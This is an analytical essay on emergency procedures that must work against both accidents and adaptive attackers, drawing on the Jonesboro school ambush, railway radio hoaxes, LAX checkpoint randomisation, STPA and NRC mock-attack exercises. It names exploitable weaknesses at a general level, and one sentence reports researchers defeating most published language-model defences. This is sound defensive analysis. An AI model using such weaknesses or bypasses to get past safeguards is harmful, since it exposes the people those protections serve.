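Injured people wait for help while the search goes on, so it is easier to justify at a suspected bombing than at every gas explosion or car fire. The guidelines apply it only to suspicious incidents. Moving victims out before treating them also shortens the time rescuers spend in a dangerous place.

Attackers can also target an evacuation. OSHA describes a scenario from official warnings in which a small explosion on a subway platform at rush hour drives the crowd up to the street, where a second bomb endangers more people. Gips (2003), in *Secondary Devices a Primary Concern*, recommends that employers use several evacuation sites, so that occupants don't all gather in one place, and choose sites that passers-by can't easily reach.

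### The false fire alarm at Westside school

On 24 March 1998, a false fire alarm sounded at Westside Middle School near Jonesboro, Arkansas, shortly after 12:35 p.m. Teachers and pupils filed outside, as they did in every drill, and two boys from the school shot at them from nearby woods. They killed four girls and a teacher and wounded ten other people, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Westside School Shooting* and the Los Angeles Times' next-day report, *5 Shot Dead at School in Arkansas; 2 Boys Held* (1998).

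The attackers were pupils, and the school had taught them the evacuation plan. A lock on the alarm or a faster response by the fire service would have done little about that knowledge.

The district now checks an unannounced alarm before evacuating, and a class doesn't always use the same exit in the monthly drills, according to WHYY's *A fire alarm sounds, then gunfire erupts*. Several states have adopted similar ideas, with limits on how long a school may wait:

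- The Illinois State Fire Marshal's *Life safety and security options related to fire alarm activation* (2018) allows schools to delay evacuation and considers three minutes enough to look for smoke and fire and to check the exit routes, inside and out, for threats.
- In schools with a suitable alarm system, the Indiana Department of Homeland Security requires a trained member of staff to start investigating within 15 seconds. After at most three minutes everyone must leave, unless somebody has confirmed that there is a gunman on the property.
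- The Minnesota State Fire Marshal's *Delayed and staged evacuations for schools* allows a delay only with prior approval and only in buildings that have either sprinklers throughout or a detailed system of smoke detectors in the corridors.

Illinois also recommends giving staff the drill schedule in advance, so that teachers can look outside first if an alarm sounds at any other time. The schedule is useful only while it stays among the staff, because a pupil who knew it could time an attack to coincide with a drill.

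### Three questions about each step

In all three cases the steps worked as intended, and an opponent used them. Designers can look for this weakness before an attack by asking, for each step, who can predict it, what that person would gain from it, and whether it is safe only if the opponent has a particular aim.

An opponent can usually predict a procedure's steps easily, since the people who follow it have to be familiar with them. Bieder and Pettersen Gould point out in *The Coupling of Safety and Security* that safety specialists want their findings to circulate as widely as possible so that others can avoid the same accident, whereas security research may have to stay confidential. A plant could keep its assembly point out of its public documents, but someone who used to work there would still know where it is.

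What the opponent gains therefore matters more. Anyone can predict that a surgeon will mark the site of an operation, but that knowledge is nearly worthless. An attacker gains much more from knowing about steps that put many people in a known place at a known time or leave something unguarded.

The question about aims catches steps that look harmless because the designer has only one kind of opponent in mind. At the invented plant, a thief, a campaigner who wants production stopped and a former employee with a grudge against the staff would each use different steps:

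| Step | Who can predict it | What an opponent could gain | The step is safe only if he doesn't want to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller closes the valves and stops the pumps | Staff and contractors | A stopped plant | Halt production |
| Siren sounds and staff leave the hall | Anyone within earshot | An empty hall for as long as the alarm lasts | Steal or tamper with equipment |
| Staff walk a fixed route | Staff and former staff | A line of people passing a known spot | Hurt the staff |
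| Staff gather beside the main gate | Anyone who has watched a drill from the road | The whole shift standing still in one place | Hurt the staff |
| Supervisor counts the staff | Staff and former staff | A supervisor who is away from the controls | Interfere with the shutdown |

Gathering at the assembly point is the most exposed step. It goes against both parts of Gips's advice, because there is only one site and it is next to a public road. A former employee could set off the sensors with a can of test gas and know to within a minute or two when the whole shift would be at the gate. He could also watch the quarterly drills to check that nothing had changed since he left.

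### Most emergencies are accidents

A safety manager might reply that the plant will have many leaks but probably no ambush. A change that slows the evacuation or confuses the staff could then kill more people in accidents than it would save from an attacker.

The schools show how strong this argument can be. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 of every 100,000 unplanned alarms are real fires and one is an ambush that would kill five people. Even if a three-minute wait always exposed the ambush, it would save only five lives. The wait would cause more deaths than it prevented if it led to a death in more than 5 of the 1,000 fires, or one in 200. Minnesota's requirement for sprinklers or smoke detection makes sense because it limits the delay to buildings where three minutes are less likely to matter.

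Ambushes of this kind are also rarer than many people believe. Campus Safety's *Fact Check* rejects the popular story that the gunman who attacked the high school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018 pulled the fire alarm to bring pupils out, calling it a myth that experts had debunked years before.

The reply is weaker when a single attack can do enormous damage. Resisting every hijacker would probably have cost lives in many of the hijackings before 2001, but the September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people. The reply also depends on the number of attacks being fixed. A procedure that offers an attacker nothing may never be attacked, and its owners could then wrongly conclude that the precaution was unnecessary.

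The engineers can compare the deaths a second assembly point would cause with the deaths it would prevent. Suppose supervisors need two more minutes to combine the counts from two sites and find out who is missing. The plant expects 0.1 serious leaks a year. If one leak in ten traps somebody, and the delay kills that person one time in ten, the second site causes 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 extra deaths a year. If an attack at the gate would kill ten people and splitting the shift would halve that, the second site saves five lives per attack. On average, it saves more lives than it loses if the chance of an attack is above 0.001 ÷ 5, or 1 in 5,000 a year.

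The engineers may not know whether the true chance is higher or lower than that, so a change that also helps in accidents would be easier to defend. On some days the wind will blow leaking gas towards the gate. With a second site on the other side of the plant, the supervisor could send the whole shift to whichever one is upwind and still make a single count. An attacker can also see the wind direction, but he would have to prepare for both sites or wait for the right weather.

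## Reworking the procedure

A second assembly point upwind of the leak would protect the invented plant's staff in both accidents and attacks. Most other changes would hinder an attacker but make the response to an ordinary leak slower, more expensive or less reliable, so the engineers have to weigh one effect against the other.

### Triggers that only some people can send

On Polish railways, any train or trackside post can send a radio signal that stops every train nearby, and the radio has no way to check who is sending it. In August 2023 people abused the signal to halt dozens of trains within a few days, according to The Record's *Two suspects arrested following Poland railway hack*. They also broadcast the Russian anthem and parts of a speech by Vladimir Putin.

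That was a reasonable design for accidents. A railway worker who sees a lorry stuck on the line can stop the trains without a key, a password or a working network. A needless stop usually just causes a delay, which is better than missing a necessary stop and risking lives.

Poland planned to move mostly to encrypted digital radio, which would keep out the hoaxers but add a system that can fail. Germany's railways already use a digital system, GSM-R. ThaiCERT's *GSM-R Railway Communication System Outage Across Germany Causes Widespread Train Service Suspension* describes an accidental failure that stopped local and long-distance trains across the country until shortly before 1 a.m. In March 2022 a fault in Poland's electronic signalling stopped traffic control in 13 of the country's 23 railway departments, according to INTOSAI Journal's *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland*.

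Authentication is easier when the sender and receiver can make arrangements in advance. American freight trains carry a device on the last wagon that applies the brakes when the locomotive sends a radio command. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025) warns that an attacker could also send brake commands, stopping a train suddenly or making its brakes fail. The messages rely on a checksum, as NIST's *CVE-2025-1727 Detail* explains, and an attacker can compute a checksum as easily as the locomotive can. A keyed code would suit this link because the two devices are on the same train and could agree on a key before it leaves, whereas the Polish signal has to work between radios with no prior arrangement.

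The invented plant could let anybody sound the siren, but use it just as a signal to leave the hall. Only the control room could tell people where to go, using the loudspeakers. A hoaxer could still empty the hall, but could no longer choose where the staff gather.

### Backups of a different design

The plant's three sensors accept the same factory password, so an opponent with a 20% chance of learning it has a 20% chance of defeating the two-out-of-three vote. Suppose the engineers buy sensors from three makers, each with its own password, and the opponent has an independent 20% chance of learning each one. He needs at least two, so his chance falls to 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10%. If one of the three is a simple device with no network connection, he needs both of the other passwords, and his chance is 0.2² = 4%.

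The simple device may be worse at detecting gas. If it misses 5% of leaks while the others miss 1%, and all three fail independently, the vote misses about 11 leaks in 10,000. The three identical sensors, which shared causes of failure, missed about 12, so the mixed set does about as well as the old one in accidents. The mixed set will cost more to maintain, since technicians have to learn three devices and stock parts for each.

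### One guard and two buildings

A defender can also make an attack harder by making part of the defence unpredictable. Suppose the plant has one night guard, who can watch either the control room or the warehouse. An attack would cost the plant £4 million at the control room or £1 million at the warehouse, but nothing at whichever one is guarded.

If the guard always watches the control room, an attacker who knows this goes to the warehouse, and the plant loses £1 million. Suppose instead that the guard watches the control room on a randomly chosen share p of nights, and the attacker knows p but not where the guard is tonight. The average losses are then:

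- 4(1 − p) if he attacks the control room
- p if he attacks the warehouse

The attacker will choose the building with the larger average loss, so the plant does best when the two losses are equal. That means 4(1 − p) = p, which gives p = 0.8. The average loss is then £0.8 million whichever building he attacks.

The random schedule does worse against accidents. Suppose fires start equally often in the two buildings, and a guard in the building puts them out. A guard who always watches the control room prevents the expensive fires, so the average loss per fire is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = £0.5 million. Under the 80% schedule it is 0.5 × 0.2 × 4 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = £0.8 million. The table also shows a guard who tosses a coin every night, and an attacker who can see where the guard is before choosing a target.

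| Guard's schedule | Loss per fire (£ million) | Loss per attack, attacker knows the odds | Loss per attack, attacker sees the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the control room | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Control room on 80% of nights | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Coin toss | 1.25 | 2 | 2.5 |

The random schedule saves £0.2 million per attack and costs an extra £0.3 million per fire, so it is worth adopting only if more than 60% of incidents are attacks. Even against an attacker, randomising can lose more than a fixed guard. A coin toss loses twice as much, because it leaves the control room unguarded half the time. If the attacker can see the guard through the fence, the 80% schedule also loses more, because he can attack the control room on the one night in five when it is unguarded.

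The guard should also use dice, since people are bad at making random choices in their heads. The method works for a trained guard who can read tonight's post from a card. It would work much less well for the evacuation, because frightened people would have to remember that today's route is different.

### Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

Police at Los Angeles airport faced a larger version of the guard's problem. They had too few officers and dogs to cover the six roads into the airport and its eight terminals, as one of the system's designers told Airport Technology's *Game theory at Los Angeles Airport*. Before 2007 they set up one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day and moved it in a fixed, repeating sequence. Anyone who wrote down the sequence could have known which roads would have no checkpoint.

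*Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes ARMOR, the software that replaced the sequence. Police used it for road checkpoints from August 2007 and for dog patrols from November. Experts estimate how much each possible attack would benefit the attacker and harm the police. The program then searches for the checkpoint odds that work best for the police if the attacker studies those odds and chooses his best reply. It uses them to draw each schedule at random. It can also account for several types of attacker, such as terrorists and petty criminals, when the police don't know which type they will face.

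Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other replies. The defender can gain by going first and committing to the odds of each action. In one of Pita and colleagues' small examples, the defender's payoff is 2 when both sides choose at the same time and 3.5 when the defender openly commits to choosing between two actions at equal odds, because the commitment changes the opponent's best reply.

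In *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (2010), Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, some of whom had helped build ARMOR, collected the evidence on whether it worked.

- In the mathematical model, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protected the airport better than six teams that chose terminals with equal odds.
- In laboratory games, volunteers tried to take gold that pirates were guarding, and earned real money according to how well they did. ARMOR's schedules did better than equal odds in every condition, whether the players could see the defence perfectly or not at all.
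- In January 2009, officers at the checkpoints found firearms in seven stops. The paper counts five arrests, although its list marks three of the seven stops as having led to none.
- Airport police and outside security experts praised the system.

The model result depends on the accuracy of the experts' estimates, and Taylor and colleagues accept that such models can be quite sensitive to errors in them. In one check, they multiplied the police's loss from a successful attack by four, and the schedules hardly changed. The laboratory games test the assumptions about attackers, but on paid volunteers rather than terrorists.

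The firearms are weak evidence because nobody published comparable figures for the old system, people with guns in their cars are not necessarily attackers, and a larger budget had let the police run several checkpoints a day instead of one. Taylor and colleagues also say that none of the evaluations effectively measured the system's cost or how many attacks it deterred. There is good evidence that weighted random schedules are better than a repeating sequence, but it doesn't show how much safer the airport became.

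### Limits that hold whatever the opponent does

Some protections don't depend on predicting what the opponent will do. A spring-loaded relief valve opens at a set pressure, whatever the controller's screen shows. A plant that stores one tonne of gas can release at most one tonne. Such limits directly reduce the worst loss, which is also the aim of a minimax choice.

They can still make accidents more frequent. Suppose the invented plant cuts its stock from ten tonnes to one and therefore takes 500 tanker deliveries a year instead of 50. With made-up figures, the comparison goes like this:

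1. A hose leaks once in 10,000 deliveries and kills 0.1 people on average. Hose leaks then kill 0.005 people a year instead of 0.0005, an increase of 0.0045.
2. The tank bursts by chance once in 10,000 years. That would kill 20 people with the old stock and two with the new, so the smaller stock saves 0.0018 lives a year.
3. In accidents, the change therefore costs 0.0027 lives a year.
4. A saboteur who burst the tank would kill 18 fewer people. The change saves lives overall if the chance of such an attack is above 0.0027 ÷ 18, or about 1 in 6,700 a year.

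The engineers can also limit how long a shutdown lasts. Netkachova and Bloomfield, in *Security Informed Safety*, recommend planning for recovery as well as prevention, because an attacker can fairly easily stop a system that shuts itself down when something goes wrong. A plant that can restart in a day instead of three loses less from every shutdown, whether a faulty sensor or an opponent caused it. But restarting a chemical plant is itself dangerous, and pressure to hurry could cause the kind of accident that shutdowns are meant to prevent.

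### Decisions left to people

*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes a reactor explosion in 2014 during a restart at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators had replaced the catalyst, the pellets that speed up the reaction, and were warming the reactor with a liquid called ethylbenzene. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene and the catalyst could not react with each other. Tests had once shown this, but the composition of the catalyst had changed since then and nobody had repeated the tests. The ethylbenzene did react with the catalyst, and the pressure rose.

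The plant's managers seem to have relied on the operators to notice anything strange and stop the process. But the operators had no training in starting up the plant, expected alarms and pressure swings during a restart, and had no display of how fast the temperature was rising. They thought the reactor was warming too slowly, so they added heat.

Human judgement can also work very well. On 11 September 2001, US air traffic controllers quickly cleared the sky of aircraft. The country had never done this before, and no fixed list written for earlier hijackings would have included it. Paul Schulman, writing in the book by Bieder and Pettersen Gould, gives this as an example of experienced staff serving safety and security at once.

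The controllers were doing their usual work on an unfamiliar scale, while the operators at Moerdijk had poor information and were doing work that was new to them. A procedure should therefore specify where people may depart from it, who decides, what that person can see, how long the decision may take and what happens if nobody decides. It can also list the steps that need no further approval, as computer security teams do with preapproved containment.

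At the invented plant, the control-room operator could check cameras at both assembly points and announce one of them. If she has announced nothing by the time staff reach the hall door, they go to whichever site the windsock shows is upwind. She can't cancel the evacuation, so if an opponent deceives or threatens her, or if she is the opponent, the worst she can do is send people to the wrong one of the two sites. For accidental leaks, the drawbacks are some training and perhaps a few seconds of hesitation at the door.

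### Leveson's case for one analysis

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who ran the experiment with 27 student programs described earlier, argues that safety and security are one problem. She thinks engineers in both fields should start from the losses they want to prevent and the system states that could lead to them. For example, a vessel over its pressure limit is dangerous whether a valve stuck or somebody closed it.

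She points out that no protective device failed at Moerdijk. When the liquid in one vessel rose too high, an automatic system closed the line to the flare, which burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas. The pressure then rose too fast for the relief valves, and the reactor burst. The automatic system worked as its designers intended, so making each component more reliable would not have helped.

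Her argument is partly practical, since engineers control the design of their plant but know little about who might attack it, and a few dangerous states can have many causes. She has also applied the idea to Stuxnet, arguing that a mechanical limit on the centrifuges' speed would have protected them from both a worm and a confused operator.

Leveson's method is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. On the invented plant, it would go as follows:

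1. The engineers list the losses they want to avoid, such as deaths, and the states that could lead to them. One such state is gas in the hall while people are there. Another is staff standing somewhere dangerous.
2. They draw a diagram of who controls what. The controller commands the valves, pumps and siren and gets readings from the sensors. The supervisor directs the staff and gets a head count.
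3. They ask how each command could be unsafe. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four ways: nobody gives a command that safety requires, somebody gives an unsafe one, a command comes too early or too late, or it stops too soon or lasts too long.
4. They work out what could cause each unsafe command. To cover security, they also ask how an opponent could forge, change, block or read the signals involved.

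The table shows one result for each of the four ways in step 3.

| Unsafe command | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause | Change that helps with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The siren stays silent during a leak | A technician calibrated every sensor from a faulty bottle | An intruder silences two sensors | A mechanical gauge that sounds the siren if the tank's pressure drops suddenly |
| The siren sends staff to the gate when the gate is dangerous | Wind blows the gas that way | An attacker is waiting there | Two assembly points and an operator who checks before naming one |
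| The valves close before the pumps stop, and pressure builds up | A relay sticks | An intruder blocks the command to the pumps | A spring-loaded relief valve |
| The siren stops while gas remains, and staff go back in | Dust clogs the sensors | An intruder replays normal readings | Somebody with a handheld detector checks the hall first |

Covering deliberate causes took only one extra question in step 4, and each change deals with both an accident and an attack. Netkachova and Bloomfield have similarly adapted HAZOP, the chemical industry's usual method, in which a team goes through a design and considers deviations such as "no flow" in each pipe. They add security prompts and bring security specialists into the team.

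Evidence that STPA works better than older methods is limited. Leveson writes that very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP exist, and she considers one at a fertilizer plant the most useful. An expert HAZOP team recommended 436 actions there but missed a problem with a gas supply valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate team that knew nothing of the fire applied STPA to the same design information, and the researchers concluded that the main difference was what the HAZOP had not adequately considered. The comparison covers one plant and one accident, is reported by Leveson, who invented STPA, and did not test whether STPA finds attacks.

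### An opponent who adapts to the fix

Schulman's chapter makes the main objection to treating the cause of a failure as unimportant. Preventing accidents is hard enough, he writes, but it is a different challenge when failure is "part of a learning system with the ability to develop counter-strategy". His example is the reinforced cockpit door, which the Germanwings co-pilot used to lock out his captain.

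Airport screening is another example. US airports installed metal detectors and began searching passengers in the early 1970s, after a wave of hijackings. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention measures, summarises Lum, Kennedy and Sherley's review of five studies. The review found that hijackings fell by about six per unit of time after the change, while other terrorist attacks, such as bombings and hostage-taking, rose by about 6.8. The combined total did not change significantly. Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so they are weak evidence about airports today, and bombings could have increased for other reasons. But we would expect this pattern if some attackers changed their methods.

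Leveson could answer that the screening still kept weapons off aircraft. Taylor and colleagues judge their own system the same way, holding that the checkpoints have protected the airport if they cause an attacker to go somewhere else. That is a fair measure for the airport's police, but not for a government that has to protect every possible target. STPA lets the people responsible for the system decide which losses to list, and if their list is narrow, the analysis will miss attacks that move elsewhere.

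A more basic difficulty is that analysts who ignored the cause of a dangerous state could identify the state but could not choose between the guard's schedules. A fire and an attack involve the same dangerous state, an unguarded building in trouble, and the same losses, but the fixed schedule is better for fires and the random one is better for attacks.

Leveson's approach therefore seems right for finding what could go wrong, and for fixes that block a dangerous state completely, as a relief valve of adequate size does. The cause matters again when the engineers must divide a limited budget among partial fixes. After choosing a fix, they should add it to the diagram, run the analysis again, and ask what a person who knew about the fix would do next. At the invented plant, for example, the new mechanical gauge gives a hoaxer another way to set off the siren.

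### What to keep secret

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist, published a set of rules for military ciphers. The best known is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system, as long as the key remains secret. An army can change a key in minutes, but replacing the machines and retraining the clerks may take years, and too many people know how a system works for it to stay secret that long.

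The rule also applies to emergency procedures. For each part, the engineers can ask how quickly they could replace it if an opponent learned it. The invented plant could change a password, or the code word that confirms an alarm, within an hour. It can't quickly change the siren, the escape routes or how the sensors vote, and every former employee knows them, so these parts have to work even against somebody who knows them.

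ARMOR follows this principle. Taylor and colleagues write that knowing about the system does not reduce its effectiveness, because its schedules already assume an attacker who has studied the odds. Its designers welcomed news coverage, since publicity may deter attackers. Only the schedule drawn for the coming days has to stay secret. Milind Tambe, one of the designers, says in *Police behaving predictably* that someone who stole the software and all its inputs would still have to match the result of rolling 50 dice. Similarly, the plant could publish the 80% figure but has to keep secret where the guard is posted each night, because an attacker who learns this doubles the average loss from £0.8 million to £1.6 million.

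Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a procedure's security shouldn't depend on secrecy, but nobody has to publish the details, and hiding them may still slow an opponent down. In an accident, however, secrecy can slow cooperation between emergency services, as Schulman notes. A fire crew from the next town needs to know where the valves are and can't wait for somebody to find the person with the password. Steps that strangers have to carry out should therefore contain no secrets.

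A list of weaknesses that the engineers have found but not yet fixed is an exception. It is not part of the procedure, and nobody needs it during a leak, but it would help an opponent decide where to start. If the list gets out, the plant can't replace it as it would a password, so the engineers should show it to few people and fix the weaknesses as fast as they can.

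## Testing by random trial and by attack

After reworking the procedure, the engineers at the invented plant need to test whether it works. They can run it many times under ordinary conditions and count the failures, or they can ask someone to try to defeat it.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose the engineers release a little harmless test gas 3,000 times, at random times and places in the hall, and the alarm works every time. The true failure rate could still be above zero, but if it were 1 in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The engineers can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

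If n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the Rule of Three. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, derives it by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the failure rate p. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so p is about 3/n. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, say the approximation is very accurate for large n.

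A short run of successes is weak evidence of a low failure rate. If 20 quarterly drills in a row go well, the plant's procedure could still fail in 14% of emergencies. The student programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment each passed 200 random tests, which shows only that a program fails on fewer than about 1.5% of inputs. The worst of them failed on about 1%, and a program with that failure rate passes 200 random tests about one time in seven. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes three million trials without a failure.

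O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, limits the rule to independent trials with a constant probability of failure. Future cases must also resemble the trials. If the engineers did all their testing in summer, the result might not apply in January, when cold could slow the sensors. They could fix that by testing in January too. More random trials would not help much against an opponent, because he doesn't choose his cases at random.

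### A sorting program and a list chosen to slow it down

Quicksort, a common method for putting a list in order, shows how large the difference can be. A naive version works as follows:

1. Take the first item in the list and compare every other item with it.
2. Put the smaller items before it and the larger ones after it.
3. Do the same to each of the two parts, and carry on until no part has more than one item.

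If the items arrive in random order, the first one usually belongs somewhere in the middle, so the parts shrink quickly. Sorting 100,000 items then takes about 2 million comparisons on average, though the usual approximation, 2n ln n, gives 2.3 million. If the list is already in order, the first item is the smallest, so one part is empty and the other contains all the remaining items. The program makes 99,999 comparisons, then 99,998, and so on down to 1, about 5 billion in total. A computer that makes 100 million comparisons a second would sort the random list in about 0.02 seconds and the ordered one in about 50 seconds.

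Random tests would practically never find this problem. Even for a list of 100 items, the chance that a random order produces the maximum number of comparisons is about 1 in 10^128. An opponent who has read the program can construct such an order on the first try. Ordinary users can also cause the problem, because people often sort lists that are already in order, so random tests can miss accidental failures too.

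Choosing the comparison item at random mostly solves the problem. Sorting any list of 100,000 different items then takes about 2 million comparisons on average, and an opponent can't prepare a slow list unless he can predict the program's random choices. The plant's night guard used the same idea when he rolled dice to choose his post.

In 2003 two computer scientists, Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach, used the same kind of gap to disable working systems. They attacked hash tables, which use a formula to assign each item to one of many bins so that a program can find it quickly. If a program stores 10,000 items in 10,000 bins and compares each new item with those already in its bin, it makes about 5,000 comparisons when the items spread out at random, but about 50 million when an opponent picks items that all go into one bin. Crosby and Wallach sent chosen items to a program that monitors networks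 for intruders, at less than the speed of a dial-up modem, and within six minutes it missed up to 71% of its traffic. The remedy was to include a secret random number in the formula, much like the key to a cipher.

AI safeguards have a similar problem. In 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences for language models and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the defences' developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

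### Nuclear plants rehearse for accidents and for attacks

A drill tests whether people can carry out a procedure, usually in a scenario that the procedure's owner has written. A red-team exercise tests whether people assigned to act as opponents can defeat the procedure. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules require US nuclear power plants to do both.

For accidents, a reactor's designers work from design-basis accidents, a fixed list of events that the plant must be able to withstand. One example is a break in the largest pipe that carries cooling water. For attacks, the owner works from a design-basis threat, which the NRC defines as a general description of the attributes of potential attackers. It has been part of the agency's rules since 1979. The public version, in the eCFR's *Purpose and scope*, includes:

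- Well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or be killed, in one group or several, and who may use stealth or a diversion.
- Help from an insider, who may just provide information or may disable alarms and join the fighting.
- Automatic weapons, explosives and vehicles.
- Bombs in vehicles on land or water, and cyber attacks.

The public text of the threat description gives no number of attackers. Attackers can look for something the description leaves out, whereas a pipe will not break differently because it is on a list. The description covers land, water and the internet but not the air, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations*. Lyman (2026) writes in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* that the attackers of September 2001 had considered a nuclear plant near New York and rejected it partly because they wrongly thought its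 airspace was protected. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long campaigned for stricter reactor security.

The two kinds of exercise also differ in who designs them and what counts as success:

| | Emergency exercise | Force-on-force exercise |
|---|---|---|
| How often | At least every two years | At least every three years |
| Who wrote the scenario in 2025 | The plant's owner, with NRC review | NRC inspectors |
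| What the staff face | A simulated accident, or at least once every eight years a simulated attack | A mock attack by a trained team |
| What counts as success | Staff and outside agencies carry out the emergency plan | Guards stop the attackers from destroying a complete set of vital equipment |

Emergency exercises can also be too easy. A task force report published by the NRC proposed making their events and timing less predictable. In the slides *Hostile Action-Based Exercise Lessons Learned*, NRC specialist Schrader questions whether exercises make help available earlier than a real attack would allow. According to the NRC's *HAB Drill Issue Summary*, drill organisers also found that security staff and outside agencies needed to agree on what words such as "neutralized", "down" and "killed" meant.

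### A lockdown that kept out the emergency staff

Rehearsing an accident and an attack together can reveal problems that separate exercises would miss. In May 2014 the neighbouring Salem and Hope Creek plants in New Jersey held an emergency exercise that included a simulated attack. The authorities locked down the area around the plants so that the attackers could not escape or get reinforcements.

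The lockdown also kept out the engineers and managers who were supposed to staff the emergency centres, because there were too few police officers and guards to escort them in. Other staff tried to help from elsewhere, but the plant's firewalls limited their access to current information about the reactors. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Emergency Preparedness*, retells this from a conference talk by a representative of the plants' owner.

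The lockdown was a sensible response to an attack, and calling in more staff was sensible for an accident, but the two measures conflicted. A real attacker could have benefited from that conflict without knowing about it in advance.

### How a mock attack works

The NRC has inspected plants with force-on-force exercises since 1991, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). It suspended them after the September 11 attacks and started a redesigned programme in 2004. The NRC's background paper on the programme and the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describe how the exercises worked in 2025:

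1. Inspectors spent a week at the plant. They toured it, studied its defences and tried out attacks on a model of the site. With advice from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command, they wrote scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses.
2. The mock attackers turned the scenarios into detailed plans, which the inspectors approved and gave to the owner. Over the next two weeks the attackers rehearsed, while the owner prepared the simulations and could object to anything unrealistic or beyond the design-basis threat.
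3. The mock attackers then assaulted the plant with blank-firing weapons and laser equipment that records hits. One group of guards defended against them while the normal guard force continued to protect the real plant.

The attackers tried to reach a target set and simulate destroying it. A target set is the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or expose the spent fuel. If two pumps can each cool the core, for example, the attackers would have to disable both.

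An exercise counted as effective if the guards carried out their strategy and protected the target set. It was marginal if the attackers destroyed part of the set, and ineffective if the guards failed to protect it. It was indeterminate if something odd made the result unreliable, such as guards winning with tactics outside their plan or training. Calling such a win indeterminate makes sense because the inspectors were testing the plan, and improvised tactics might not work next time.

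### Results since the 1990s

By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating. At 27 of the 57 (47%), the guards failed to prevent a simulated meltdown, even though the owners had strengthened their security before the tests. Lyman writes that the embarrassed industry persuaded the NRC to shut the programme down that summer. The agency reinstated it after staff objected, including David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the tests, and the dispute reached the press.

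Plants have done much better since then. In 2025 the NRC ran 33 exercises in 18 inspections, 17 at power plants and one at a nuclear fuel facility. It rated 30 exercises effective, one marginal and two ineffective, and cancelled three others because of bad weather or a gap in government funding. From 2018 to 2025 it rated eight exercises ineffective, never more than two in a year. All eight led to findings of "very low" security significance, the mildest rating.

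Two failures in 33 exercises is about 6%, but this is not the chance that a real attack would succeed. Inspectors designed the scenarios to exploit weaknesses, with access to the plant that few attackers would have, so a typical attacker might succeed less often. But a capable attacker could choose which plant to attack. If 3 of 54 plants had a serious weakness, a random choice would select one of them about one time in 18, while an attacker who knew which three they were could always pick one. The NRC withholds the details of serious findings to keep such information from attackers.

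### Criticism of the mock attacks

A plant knows the date of the exercise weeks ahead, and some of its staff see the attack plan. A real attacker gives no notice, so the plant may be better prepared for the exercise than for a real attack, and winning the exercise does not show that it would win without notice. Some notice is hard to avoid, because the owner needs a second guard force and has to keep people with real weapons away from people with blanks. Guards can also lose even when they know an attack is coming, as the failures of the 1990s show.

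Critics also question the mock attackers' independence. The industry's lobbying group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, manages one of the two teams, and two companies that own reactors, Entergy and NextEra, manage the other. The NRC replied in 2025 that its inspectors and the military advisers supervised the teams, and that the agency wrote the scenarios and supplied the laser equipment. Those safeguards limited how much an attacker could hold back, but an attacker might still do so to some degree without anyone being able to prove it.

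The NRC is now giving owners a larger role. King (2026), in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*, a proposal from the agency's senior staff manager, recommended several changes:

- Owners could write the scenarios themselves, after the NRC chose the targets, the routes of attack and the attackers' capabilities, and the NRC would approve the results.
- A score would cap how many features of the design-basis threat a scenario could include. The industry would develop the scoring method, and the NRC would review it.
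- Exercises would no longer test some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as entering through narrow openings in the security boundary. Other inspections would cover them.
- The labels "effective" and "ineffective" would disappear, and failing an exercise would no longer count as a violation in itself.

King explained that the changes would follow parts of the NRC's approach to emergency exercises, including scenarios written by the owner. Owner-written scenarios work reasonably well for accidents, because a leak doesn't exploit the owner's blind spots. But an attack exercise also needs to test the owner's assumptions about how attackers will behave. King's paper acknowledged that the changes could make NRC oversight seem less direct and that owners' scenarios might vary in quality.

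King argued that the labels had created a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios, and that pauses and simulations can distort results. Owners who expect a penalty for losing have a reason to argue for easier attacks, so removing the penalty might make them more willing to look for weaknesses. But without the labels, the annual report to Congress will no longer give the number of effective and ineffective exercises, which would make a decline harder to see.

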